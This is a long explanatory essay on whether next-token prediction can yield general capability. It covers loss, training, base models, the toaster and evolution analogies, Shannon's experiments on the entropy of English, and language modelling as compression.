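# Can a System Trained Only to Predict Become Generally Capable? The Toaster Analogy and the Evidence

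## What does it mean to train a system only to predict?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict what comes next in a piece of writing by training on a very large body of text. People now use such programs to write software, draft essays and work on open problems in mathematics, but they disagree about whether training in prediction could ever produce such broad abilities. One side argues that no improvement in how a toaster browns bread will lead it to spread jam, and that there is likewise no reason to expect a program built to guess the next word to learn to reason. The other side answers that text describes almost everything, and that a program cannot predict it well without learning much of what it describes.

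Melanie Mitchell recalls in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that critics dismissed early language models as "stochastic parrots" and "autocomplete on steroids", while current ones often seem to understand language and the world. Critics still dismiss them in similar terms. Tyler Austin Harper argued in The Atlantic in June 2025 that the models write by "making statistically informed guesses" about the next word. Kelsey Piper replied in 2026, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, that this description leaves readers worse informed than before. The disagreement is partly about wording, because "it just predicts the next word" can describe the form of a program's output, how its developers trained it, or a supposed limit on what it can do, and people switch between these meanings without noticing.

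### Tokens and the loss

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are sometimes whole words and sometimes pieces of words. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026), a set of lecture notes for mathematicians, shows "I've never tickled an echidna!" split into ten tokens. The word "never" stays whole, while "tickled" becomes "tick" and "led", and "echidna" becomes "ech", "id" and "na".

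Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Next-token prediction consists of producing such a list. To generate text, a program picks one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

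The loss measures how good the list was. For a single prediction, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A probability of 0.5 on the true token gives a loss of 1 bit, a probability of 0.01 gives about 6.6 bits, and a probability of 1 gives 0. Each halving of the probability adds one more bit, without limit, so the loss is large when the model gives almost no probability to the token that comes next. In the example above, the loss is about 1.2 bits if the text continues with "all" and about 3.6 bits if it continues with "that".

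The logarithm is there because probabilities multiply along a passage and logarithms add. If the model gives 0.5 to one token and 0.01 to the next, the pair has probability 0.005 and costs 7.6 bits, the sum of the two separate costs. Over a stretch of T tokens, the quantity that training lowers is the average:

L = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ p(true token at position t | all the tokens before it)

This average has a minimum above zero, because text is not fully predictable. On a transcript of fair coin flips, no predictor can expect to average a loss below 1 bit per flip. Williamson states more generally that a model that matched its source exactly would still have an expected loss equal to the source's entropy, which is Claude Shannon's measure of unpredictability. Perfect prediction therefore means giving each possible continuation its true probability rather than identifying the next word with certainty.

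### How training changes the model

The model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens. The parameters start out random, and at first the model spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an even spread gives a loss of about 16.6 bits per token.

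Training repeats one cycle many times. The training program takes a batch of text, has the model assign probabilities at every position, and averages the losses. It then calculates, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower that average, and how steeply. It shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to the next batch. This procedure, called gradient descent, replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the parameters together, ∇L is the list of slopes, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Nobody needs to label the text, because it already contains the correct answers. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the model makes each prediction from the real text, even when its previous guess was wrong.

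Williamson shows what the cycle does to a small model trained on Shakespeare. Given the prompt "to be or not" after 200 steps, the model produces near-random letters. After 1,000 steps it writes mostly real words, "To be or nothing are good men", and puts a character's name in capitals before a speech. After 2,400 steps it continues "To be or not to be some of you shall know", which means little but sounds like the plays. Gradient descent found parameter settings that use regularities in spelling and in how a script marks its speakers, without anyone writing rules for them, because both help to predict the text.

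This holds for large models too. Engineers choose the data, the number of parameters and the general architecture (today usually the transformer, a type of neural network that passes a sequence of tokens through a stack of layers). They do not choose how the finished model gets from a context to a prediction. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the company's Claude models learn their own strategies during training, and that these strategies are inscrutable to the models' developers.

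The strategies that researchers have managed to reconstruct have often been strange. Williamson cites a small transformer that learned to add whole numbers modulo 113, which is addition on a clock with 113 hours, by using a form of the Fourier transform, a technique for breaking things down into waves. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes a case from Claude. A line break is a token, so a model reading text of fixed width has to predict where each line will end. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude represents quantities such as the number of characters already on the line as positions along spiral curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. These cases show that the training objective doesn't dictate the method a model learns, though the method need not be sophisticated, because gradient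 descent will keep a memorised phrase as readily as a general rule if the phrase lowers the loss.

### Base models and what comes after

Developers call this first and usually largest stage pretraining, and they call the resulting model a base model. All later training is post-training. It usually begins with instruction tuning, in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but from a chosen set of instructions and good responses. Preference alignment comes next. People mark the better of two responses, and reinforcement learning or a similar method makes similar responses more likely. Developers also apply reinforcement learning to problems with checkable answers, making the outputs that led to correct answers more likely.

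A base model may continue a question instead of answering it. When Piper asked OpenAI's old GPT-2 who was president in 1880, it continued the question as if it were a fragment of a history book, with an invented story about the "first president ever to resign under fire". GPT-2 is a very weak predictor, as Piper says, and its small size partly explains the invention. Its failure to respond to the question has more to do with the training objective, since questions on the web are often followed by something other than their answers. The layout of the prompt can partly fix this. Jurafsky and Martin point out that if the text asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and then has "A:", the most likely next token is "Charles", followed by "Darwin", because the training data contains many lists of questions with their answers.

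A model that has gone through reinforcement learning still outputs a probability for every possible next token, so in form it remains a next-token predictor. But those probabilities are no longer estimates of how some existing text continues. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a dirty joke. ChatGPT may be able to predict that the joke most likely ends in a swear word, and still write a different punchline because its training discouraged swearing. Strictly, then, only base models are "trained only to predict". There is a separate dispute about how much of a finished assistant's ability was already in its base model. Piper credits post-training with nearly all of the intelligent behaviour, while some of her critics credit the base model.

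### Objective, ability and aim

An objective is part of the training procedure. For a base model, it is the formula for the average loss, which is known exactly. An ability is something the finished system can do, such as translating a sentence, and it can be established only by testing. An aim is an outcome that the system steers towards across varying circumstances, though a system may not have one. People arguing about prediction often infer a system's abilities or aims directly from its objective.

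*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) argues against inferring that a model can only predict tokens because it learned by predicting them. Its example is two imaginary models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. The first can answer questions about who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but gives poor advice on whisking an egg. Both work by next-token prediction, so that cannot explain the difference between them. The explanation has to mention what each model learned about how words in its field go together. The paper's other main argument is that a language model becomes a question answerer once developers optimise it for answering, just as Play-Doh, originally a wallpaper cleaner, became a toy once its makers started to refine it as one. The baseball argument applies to a pure predictor, but the Play-Doh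 argument depends on post-training and so does not apply to base models.

Even the people who train a model cannot tell from its objective what it will be able to do. They can forecast its loss fairly easily, because loss falls along a smooth curve as they add parameters, data and computing power. Williamson notes that predicting which questions a model with a given loss will answer correctly is a much subtler matter. Models also learn some things that nobody wanted them to learn. For example, if the professors in the training text are mostly men, a model lowers its loss by predicting "he" after "The professor said that".

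Alexander compares training on prediction to evolution. Natural selection shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is thinking about the sum. He concedes that the parallel is loose, and that a closer one is the neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. The comparison with evolution still shows that a narrow selection criterion can produce abilities that are not part of the criterion. It doesn't show that predicting text is such a criterion, and evolution has also produced a vast number of organisms that do very few things.

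We also can't safely infer a system's aims from its training objective. A system trained to predict need not aim to predict, just as the celibate monk in Alexander's example doesn't try to reproduce, even though evolution built his brain for reproduction. The page on If Anyone Builds It goes further and forecasts that a very good predictor would probably end up with strange pursuits of its own. That claim about how training turns out needs more support than the distinction between objective and aim. Abilities don't reveal aims either. A base model that convincingly continues a murderer's confession has shown only that it can write one. The toaster argument is about ability, and a predictor could be broadly capable without having any aims.

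### What would count as general

General capability means competence across many kinds of task, including tasks the system wasn't separately trained for. A toaster is at the bottom of the range. *Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology*, a 2008 paper on minds and machines, calls it an autonomous system that "can only toast bread", and only when a person plugs it in, puts in the bread and presses the switch. A chess program is far more impressive, but it is almost as narrow as a toaster.

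The ordering becomes contentious further up. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the common picture of a single ladder from narrow AI through human-level "artificial general intelligence" to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the broader the range of goals and environments. Because there are very many goals and environments, and no uniquely correct way to sort or weigh them, any overall score depends on the choices of whoever built the scale. A system might score 3.56 under one scheme, they write, and quite differently under an equally reasonable one. Comparing AI with humans does not help much, because human abilities are uneven too. People learn languages easily but cannot work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Chilson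 and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and poor at others, with mistakes that few people would make.

How much this matters depends on how strongly performance on different tasks is correlated. If systems that do well on one kind of task nearly always do well on the rest, a single number loses little information, however arbitrary its weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel likewise say that a linear scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. They allow that puzzle-solving may go together with broader abilities in humans, but see no reason to assume the same of a machine with a different architecture and history.

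Their practical advice holds even for someone who still accepts the ladder. A single result, whether a bizarre failure or a brilliant success such as a high IQ score, does not show whether a system is generally capable. If a model solves a hard geometry problem and then miscounts the chairs in a photograph, those results are evidence only about its ability to do geometry and count chairs. To learn how general the model is, a tester needs a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody trained it to do.

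## What does the toaster analogy claim, and where can it fail?

Someone who accepts the toaster argument has little need for such tests, because the argument rules out broad ability in advance. In numbered steps:

1. Optimising a system gives it only the abilities that its scored output calls for.
2. Browning bread does not call for spreading jam.
3. Predicting the next word does not call for reasoning.
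4. Therefore a better toaster will not spread jam, and a better word predictor will not reason.

The conclusion follows only if "calls for" means the same thing in every premise, but it is easy to use the phrase in two senses. An output calls for an ability directly when producing the output is itself a use of that ability, as making toast is a use of the ability to brown bread. It calls for an ability indirectly when the ability isn't part of the output but would improve it. Writing down the answer to a sum doesn't directly call for adding, since a pupil could copy the answer from a neighbour. It does call for adding indirectly, because adding is the best way to get the answer right when there is nobody to copy from.

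In the direct sense, premise 3 is easy to accept, because a list of probabilities is not reasoning, but premise 1 is false. The small transformer that learned clock arithmetic was scored only on its answers, yet gradient descent gave it a form of the Fourier transform, which was not part of the score. In the indirect sense, premise 1 is much more plausible, but defending premise 3 would require showing that reasoning does not help predict any of the text the model trains on. Jam does nothing for the browning of bread, so premise 2 is true in both senses, and the toaster example makes the ambiguity hard to notice.

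### Three claims behind the comparison

The blogger Boris the Brave (2026), in *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*, complains that people hear "next token prediction" and conclude that language models cannot do some task, aren't really doing cognition, or are just guessing. Each conclusion needs different evidence. A sceptic might mean that training never rewards the ability, that training rewards it but fails to produce it, or that the ability would appear without real understanding.

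The LessWrong commenter ws27a made the claim about reward without qualification, writing that optimising for next-word prediction "cannot and will never incentivize learning robust internal algorithms" for chess or any other game. A chess engine can keep suggesting legal moves forever, but ws27a expected a GPT model in an unfamiliar game to suggest an illegal move eventually, and larger models only to take longer to do so.

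Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, replied to ws27a that GPT-4 was bad at chess because chess skill lowers the loss by only a tiny amount. That is still a reward, though a small one. Suppose an ability raises the probability a model gives the true next token from 0.1 to 0.9. Each time such a token comes up, the ability lowers the loss by log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. If that happens once in a million tokens, the average loss falls by only 0.0000032 bits per token. But Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens, and at that rate the ability would help 15 million times.

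Whether the model learns the ability depends partly on what else it could use the same parameters for. *Against LLM Reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point about addition, which is a small part of the training text and competes for parameters with other rules and memorised facts. The reward for learning an algorithm also depends on the training data. The same essay describes a GPT-style model that was trained on records of the board game Othello, learned to predict legal moves and formed an internal representation of the board. In these records, the position of the pieces matters for predicting almost every token. So the claim that prediction never rewards learning an algorithm for any game is too strong, although it may have been nearly right about chess in ordinary web text.

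Training can also fail to produce an ability that would lower the loss. Nagarajan and Bachmann (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, argue that in certain classes of task, training on the true preceding tokens can fail to produce an accurate next-token predictor at all. The toaster analogy doesn't fit this kind of failure, because nobody scores a toaster on jam. A closer analogy is a manufacturer who scores toasters by how much people enjoy their breakfast, but can adjust only the spring and the heating element. Spreading jam would raise the score, but no adjustment to those parts would make the toaster do it. A sceptic who raises this objection to a language model has to identify the tasks on which training gets stuck, and the model's success on other tasks would not answer the objection.

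*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) gives another reason for doubt. It argues that current models turn every problem into one of learning language patterns, and that they succeed because people have already done most of the work by structuring the problem, designing the architecture and supplying the data. The model then has only simple computation left to do, "such as gradient descent". This is a serious point about autonomy, since a system that needs people to set up its problems lacks something that people have. It is less persuasive about reasoning, because a simple procedure like gradient descent can produce a complicated result.

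The claim that a predictor lacks understanding is different, because it grants the ability. The toaster analogy doesn't support this claim, because the analogy is about what a toaster can't do. Someone who first says that a predictor can't solve a problem, and then says that it solved the problem without understanding, has abandoned the analogy. Part of the claim about understanding is still testable. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes "shortcut learning", in which a system gets the right answers from statistical associations in its training data and then fails when those associations no longer hold. If this is what a lack of understanding means, it will cause failures on unfamiliar tasks, and the dispute is about ability. If a lack of understanding never affects performance, it has no bearing on whether a predictor can be generally capable. Whether text by itself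 carries any meaning to understand is a separate argument.

### The toaster, the chess engine and the text predictor

A toaster differs from a text predictor in at least three relevant ways. A chess engine is like the toaster in some of these ways and like the predictor in others, so comparing it with both helps show which differences affect whether the analogy holds.

| | Toaster and spreading jam | Chess engine and translating French | Text predictor and reasoning |
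|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system learn? | No | Some engines do | Yes, during training |
| Would the ability improve the score? | No | No | Yes, on some tokens |
| Does the input carry information about the ability? | No | No | Yes |

A toaster's mechanism is fixed, so apart from wear, it works the same after ten thousand slices as it did on the first. A language model's computations, by contrast, depend on its training. A defender of the analogy can respond by comparing training to the design of toasters instead of their use. Suppose engineers can change anything about a toaster and keep every change that improves browning. They might add a camera that watches the bread's colour, even though nobody asked for that ability, but they would never add a jam spreader, because it wouldn't improve browning. New abilities therefore require a process that can create new mechanisms, but that process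 doesn't determine which abilities will appear.

Engineers wrote much of the chess knowledge in IBM's Deep Blue by hand, while DeepMind's later AlphaZero started from random parameters and learned by playing against itself. AlphaZero found strategies that nobody had specified, and in that respect it resembles a language model far more than a toaster. Its training produced various chess skills, such as protecting the king and playing endgames, all of which affect who wins. It didn't learn French, because French never occurs in its input and knowing French would not help it win, so the toaster argument is correct for a system like this.

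It therefore matters how much else a task depends on. In the comments on Scott Alexander's post at Astral Codex Ten, one reader pointed out that an industrial welding robot does a single human job very well without needing the rest of a welder's life, and thought that a "CEO robot" could likewise just do its job. Another replied that a robot running a company would do worse than a human unless it had at least a rudimentary understanding of how people interact. On the description in Wei's *Intuitions on Language Models* (2024), predicting text looks more like running a company than like welding. Wei calls it "extreme multi-task learning" because different missing words require knowledge of geography, the ability to translate, or a sense of where people are standing in a kitchen.

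A toaster and a language model also differ in their input. A toaster receives bread, electricity and a dial setting, none of which carries information about jam. A language model's input includes proofs, arguments, repair manuals and, almost certainly, descriptions of spreading jam. But information about an activity doesn't amount to the ability to do it. A text predictor with no arm can't spread jam, however well it describes the motion.

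The toaster argument is therefore right about those abilities of text predictors that would never change the probability of any token in the training data. It is also right to consider the training objective. *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) argues that understanding the strengths and limits of language models requires considering the problem they were trained to solve, predicting the next word of internet text. But that problem depends on the text as well as the loss formula, and the toaster has nothing that corresponds to the text.

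### Skyscrapers, monkeys and gadgets

Several sceptics have used images that resemble the toaster but support different conclusions. David Deutsch, a physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, wrote in Aeon in 2012 that hoping to build a general intelligence before understanding how one works is like hoping that skyscrapers will fly once they are tall enough. He thought that adding more of what existing programs had would bring them no closer to general intelligence.

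In the abridged version of the essay from the Oxford Martin School (2012), Deutsch argues that such a machine must be possible, because the laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer to emulate any physical object, including a brain. He thinks we lack a theory of creativity, the ability to create new explanations by conjecture and criticism. He compares designing a machine to turn experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas with treating infections by balancing the bodily humours.

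But Deutsch's own argument raises a problem for the skyscraper image. He observes that humans have this ability and apes do not, so the information for it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. Natural selection produced those differences without any theory of creativity. The ability can therefore arise without a builder who understands it, although Deutsch may still be right that training on examples is the wrong kind of process. He wrote before large language models existed, and we can't tell from the image whether adding data and parameters to one is like adding floors to a building.

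The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the assumption that every improvement in a program, however trivial, is progress along a continuum that ends in true AI. He called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he borrowed from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell finds the same assumption in more recent announcements, which called Deep Blue the "first step of an AI revolution", IBM's Watson a first step into a new era of computing, and GPT-3 a "step toward general intelligence".

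The analogy of a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon is a useful check on overconfidence. The monkey does get a few metres closer, but climbing trees can't take it the rest of the way. Similarly, a better score on a narrow test can be a real improvement without being evidence of progress towards generality. This removes one reason to believe that prediction leads to general capability, but it gives no reason to believe that it doesn't, because some early gains do lead further.

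In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks also compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the moon, and he is sure that nobody will get there on winged aircraft. He adds that two hundred years ago nobody could have argued convincingly either way about chemical rockets, because nobody knew how chemical reactions and the Earth's gravity were related. This somewhat weakens the grounds for his confidence about the aircraft. Engineers can rule out wings because wings need air and there is none in space. Nobody has a comparable theory of what general capability requires, so a sceptic can't yet show where prediction would fail.

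The psychologist Steven Pinker comes closest to making the toaster argument. He defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. The definition has to include the goal because a basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win would be stupid for a team trying to lose. Since goals come from outside the system, Pinker concludes that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", and that the future holds "just better and better gadgets". He says nobody should care whether the best self-driving car would also make a good babysitter. GPT-3's goal was to extend text, and it was superb at that, but the main goal of human language is to express and perceive intentions.

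There could be as many intelligences as goals without each one needing its own machinery. Pinker says that using information means carrying out computations that reflect logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities. Such computations are useful for driving, babysitting and almost everything else. A system that acquired them for one purpose might therefore have much of what it needed for another. How much is an empirical question that Pinker's definition doesn't settle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also accept that there are many different goals and environments, but they still use "general" to describe a system that can achieve a wide range of those goals.

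Pinker's letter appeared with a reply on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*. Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence and instead gave the example of an AI that responds to every situation as Albert Einstein would have, but a thousand times faster. He argued that this AI and similar copies of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others would soon dominate the world's intellectual life, whatever one called them. Pinker answered that Einstein himself was not exceptional in many areas, including world politics, and that current AI was not heading towards a sped-up Einstein anyway. Aaronson's example shows that a machine could have very broad abilities without being magic, but not that predicting text is a way to build one, and he conceded that progress so far might not have brought such a machine any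 closer.

Pinker also wrote in 2022 that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show off how well it could fake one. He said this was because the program had no way to represent intentions. People now use language models for both tasks. These models have gone through post-training, so their use doesn't refute Pinker's view of pure predictors, but it does show that inferring a system's practical limits from a description of its goal is risky.

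### The comparison with evolution

People who think training on prediction can produce general capability point to evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced a species that does mathematics. Our ancestors didn't have more children because they could prove theorems, so premise 1 of the toaster argument is plainly false of evolution if "calls for" has its direct sense. The premise is also somewhat doubtful in the indirect sense, because quantum mechanics didn't help our ancestors either. Most likely, selection favored abilities that were useful for many ancestral problems, and these abilities carried over to problems that no ancestor faced.

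Astral Codex Ten has the most developed version of this argument. Alexander holds that calling an AI "just a next-token predictor" "confuses levels of optimization", and he distinguishes several such levels in people. At the outermost level, evolution shaped the genome. The genome can't include details specific to a person or culture, such as a mother's face or the words of a native language, and it is too small to hold many things it could include in theory, such as how to walk. So evolution built brains that learn. Their most powerful learning method, in Alexander's account, is to constantly predict sensory input, which neuroscientists call predictive coding. This produces a model of the world, which includes knowledge such as the fact that tigers pounce, and people think with that model. The neural circuits beneath it work in ways that nobody finds intuitive.

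A language model has corresponding levels, with companies in place of evolution and next-token prediction in place of predicting sensory input. Below that are whatever representations and methods training has produced, and at the bottom are oddities such as the spiral curves that Claude uses to count characters. Alexander suggests, while admitting that he is oversimplifying, that a child learns addition partly because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Once grown, the child can do a sum without thinking about the teacher's next word. On this account, the mistake is to confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does when it works on a problem.

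This argument only needs to block the inference from "next-token predictor" to "not intelligent", and it does. As one of Alexander's readers put it in the Astral Codex Ten comments, he argues only that the phrase can't settle whether language models are intelligent, not that they are. A system can have all of Alexander's levels and still be narrow. AlphaZero, which plays board games, also has a company at the top, a learning process below that, and learned strategies with a strange numerical implementation at the bottom.

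*Against LLM Reductionism* applies the evolutionary comparison directly to text in a thought experiment. A hundred thousand chimpanzees spend their lives in sensory deprivation chambers. As adults, they must predict the next word in passages from the internet, and only the best 1% reproduce. This goes on for a trillion years. At first the chimpanzees do hardly better than chance. Then a mutation spreads that makes them choose "the" and "a" more often. Later chimpanzees complete "the Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and later still they can work out from "Jeff Bezos is Amazon's CEO" how to finish "Amazon's CEO is". The essay speculates that such habits would eventually be impossible to tell apart in practice from knowledge and inference.

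The thought experiment makes it easier to imagine how selection on a dull task could favour interesting abilities. It can't show that this would happen, because it assumes that chimpanzees can acquire something like knowledge through genetic mutation, which they probably can't. The essay states this assumption and also notes that evolution and gradient descent are different processes. It leaves open whether the creatures could use their abilities outside the chamber.

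The evolution analogy also has weaknesses. Alexander calls the simple version "slightly off" because it compares evolution, the outer process for humans, with next-token prediction, the inner process for AI. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) points out that evolution optimises over generations, while a person pursues goals within a single lifetime. The genome's small size is also one reason evolution produced a learner. A language model with hundreds of billions of parameters can memorise a good deal of its training text, though far from all of it, so the pressure to find general methods may be weaker.

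Alexander prefers to compare prediction in models with prediction in people, which avoids the confusion of levels but exposes another difference. Pinker notes that GPT-3 trained on about half a trillion words, which he equates to 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children become fairly good at language after three years. Children also depend on a social and perceptual setting that the model never had. For example, hearing children of deaf parents do not learn to speak from radio and television. Alexander can reply that children also predict sights, sounds and the effects of their own actions. That may well be true, but then the success of human learning is evidence about predicting all those things, and much weaker evidence about predicting text alone.

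Natural selection and training on prediction also reward different things. Natural selection built many goals into people, including comfort, curiosity, status and the welfare of relatives. ws27a adds that no intelligent organism that we know of has imitation as its main objective; animals imitate when it helps them survive or avoid pain. But a score with a single formula can still depend on many things, as reproductive success did. A richer goal also doesn't guarantee better methods. Another commenter told ws27a that a system trained towards a goal would also settle for a crude model of the world wherever that served the goal.

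Finally, most organisms that evolution produced, such as barnacles, lack general ability. From evolution alone, a reasonable observer would conclude that a narrow criterion can lead to general ability but usually doesn't.

### What an analogy can establish

The toaster analogy is weaker than the evolution analogy because it has to support a universal rule, that optimisation never yields more than the score calls for. No number of toasters can prove that rule, and human mathematics comes close to being a counterexample that refutes it. Defenders of prediction need to show only that optimisation can yield more than the score calls for, and a single case is enough for that. But this leaves open how likely a text predictor is to become generally capable, and how much data and computing power it would take.

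An analogy can also suggest what to look for. The toaster draws attention to whether an ability affects the score, and evolution to whether abilities learned for one purpose carry over to others. To go further, someone has to show that the new case shares the features that mattered in the old one, and the argument then rests on that evidence rather than on the analogy. *Against LLM Reductionism* ends by calling its own chimpanzee metaphor faulty, and adds that "there are illustrative metaphors for LLMs, but no true ones". Finding out whether reasoning lowers the loss on real text, and whether gradient descent produces it when it does, requires studying text and gradient descent directly.

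## Why would predicting text well require knowing about other things?

In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published an experiment on how well people predict text. In the paper, *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, he observed that anyone who speaks a language has "an enormous knowledge of the statistics of the language", and uses it to correct misprints or finish someone else's sentence. He wanted to measure how predictable English is to a reader with that knowledge.

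Shannon chose a passage that his subject had never read, reduced it to the 26 letters and the space, and asked for a guess at the first character. The subject then learned the right answer and guessed the next character, with all the text so far in view. In a passage that began "The room was not very light", the subject guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly, or 69%. Most of the mistakes came at the start of a word or syllable, where more continuations were possible. In a second version, the subject kept guessing each character until right. Of 102 characters, 79 took one guess and only eight took more than five.

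Context made guesses much more accurate. With no preceding text, the best guess for the next character is a space, which is right about 18% of the time. When the subject could see the 100 preceding letters, their first guess was right 80 times in 100.

Shannon turned these counts into an estimate of the entropy of English, which is the average loss that a perfect predictor would have. Let q₁ be the share of characters that took one guess, q₂ the share that took two, and so on. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* sets out his two bounds on the entropy H:

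Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ H ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

The upper bound is the number of bits needed to write down the guess counts efficiently, one by one. This is an upper bound because anyone who could reproduce the subject's guesses could recover the passage from the counts. The lower bound is the least entropy a text could have if a perfect guesser produced those counts.

With 100 letters of context, the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. A predictor that treated all 27 characters as equally likely would need log₂ 27, or about 4.8 bits. Using letter frequencies lowers this to about 4.0, and using the two previous letters lowers it to about 3.1. The rest of the drop comes from longer patterns, including vocabulary, grammar, idiom and the passage's subject.

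Shannon didn't try to separate knowledge of the world from knowledge of English, so his results don't show how much each contributed to the improvement. His figures are also rough, because they rest on one subject's guesses at passages from one biography of Thomas Jefferson, and he noted considerable sampling error. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* reports that by 1996 a statistical model had reached 1.22 bits per character, which is within Shannon's range. Nobody would have said the model knew as much as a person, so an average score in that range is weak evidence of humanlike knowledge.

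### From the next token to the whole document

Guessing one token at a time sounds short-sighted. But a set of next-token probabilities already contains a probability for every possible document, by the chain rule of probability:

p(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The left side is the probability of the whole document. Each factor on the right is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it, which is what a language model outputs. The rule is exact and assumes nothing about language. The losses on a document's tokens add up to −log₂ of the document's probability, so training that lowers the average next-token loss raises the probability the model gives to whole real documents.

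Suppose two balance sheets both list assets of 700 and debts of 300, but one lists a net worth of 400 and the other 500. A model that can't subtract might give the two documents the same probability, while one that can subtract will give the first a much higher probability. The models differ in their predictions for only one token, but this changes the probabilities they give to the complete documents.

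The correct probability of a word also depends on what could come after it. The probability that the next word is "an" is the sum of the probabilities of all the continuations that begin with "an". After "She reached into the fruit bowl and took", those include "an apple" and "an orange". If an earlier page says that the bowl holds only apples, "an" should be nearly certain, and a predictor that ignored that page would give too much probability to "a". This doesn't guarantee that a trained model will work out the correct probabilities by looking ahead, or at all.

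### Prediction as compression

Shannon noticed that his guessing game could shorten a message. If the subject writes a dash for every correct guess and the true letter for every wrong one, an identical twin who would make the same guesses can restore the full passage from the dashes and letters. Shannon specified that the twin must be "mathematically, not just biologically identical". Two copies of any language model can meet that condition, so one can shorten a message and the other can restore it.

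The modern version is arithmetic coding. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the string "AIXI". The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The model gives "A" a probability of 0.45, so the sender keeps the part from 0 to 0.45. After "A", the model gives "I" a probability of 0.6, so the sender keeps 60% of that interval, from 0.09 to 0.36. Each further letter shrinks the interval in the same way. The sender then transmits a binary number that identifies the final interval, and a receiver with the same model repeats the steps to recover the string.

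The width of the final interval equals the probability of the text. A likely text leaves a wide interval, which takes only a few binary digits to identify. The number of digits is within a couple of bits of −log₂ of the probability, which is the total loss. Lowering the loss and shortening the compressed file are therefore the same task. Delétang and his co-authors conclude that developers already train language models for maximum compression.

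Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and then its chief scientist, used this equivalence in a 2023 lecture to explain why training on raw text might help with anything else. In the transcript, *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, he calls it mysterious that "you optimize one objective but you care about another objective" and the training still helps. He answers by imagining two files compressed together. If one file holds chemistry textbooks and the other holds laboratory reports, a good compressor will use the patterns in the first to shorten the second. The space this saves, compared with compressing each file separately, measures the structure they share. Likewise, a predictor trained on both files does better if it uses the chemistry it learns from one to predict the other. Sutskever adds that the first file may be useless for the second, in which case even the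 best compressor will save no space by compressing them together.

In 2023, Delétang and his co-authors tested how far such sharing went in Chinchilla, a language model DeepMind had trained mainly on text. They converted greyscale image patches and recorded speech into symbols and gave them to the model in 2,048-byte pieces. According to the paper's abstract, the 70-billion-parameter version compressed the images to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4%, but the figures in the main results table are 48.0% and 21.0%. By either set of figures, the model compressed the images more than PNG, a standard image format (58.5%), and the speech more than FLAC, a standard audio format (30.3%).

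The model's parameters stayed fixed throughout, so it must have picked up regularities from the earlier part of each piece, an ability called in-context learning. These regularities can be as simple as neighbouring pixels tending to have similar brightness, which a predictor can use without identifying what the picture shows. A transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained only on Wikipedia, shrank Wikipedia text to 17.0% of its size but more than doubled the size of the images. It was far smaller than Chinchilla and was trained on less varied text, so this comparison can't separate the effects of size and training text.

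These figures also leave out the size of the program. Chinchilla's parameters take up about 140 gigabytes, so if the receiver had to download the model too, the "compressed" version of each one-gigabyte test file would be about 140 times as large as the original. The model compressed Wikipedia text to 8.3% of its original size, or about 0.66 bits per byte, which is close to Shannon's lower bound for people. But its training data included Wikipedia, while Shannon's subject had never seen the passages.

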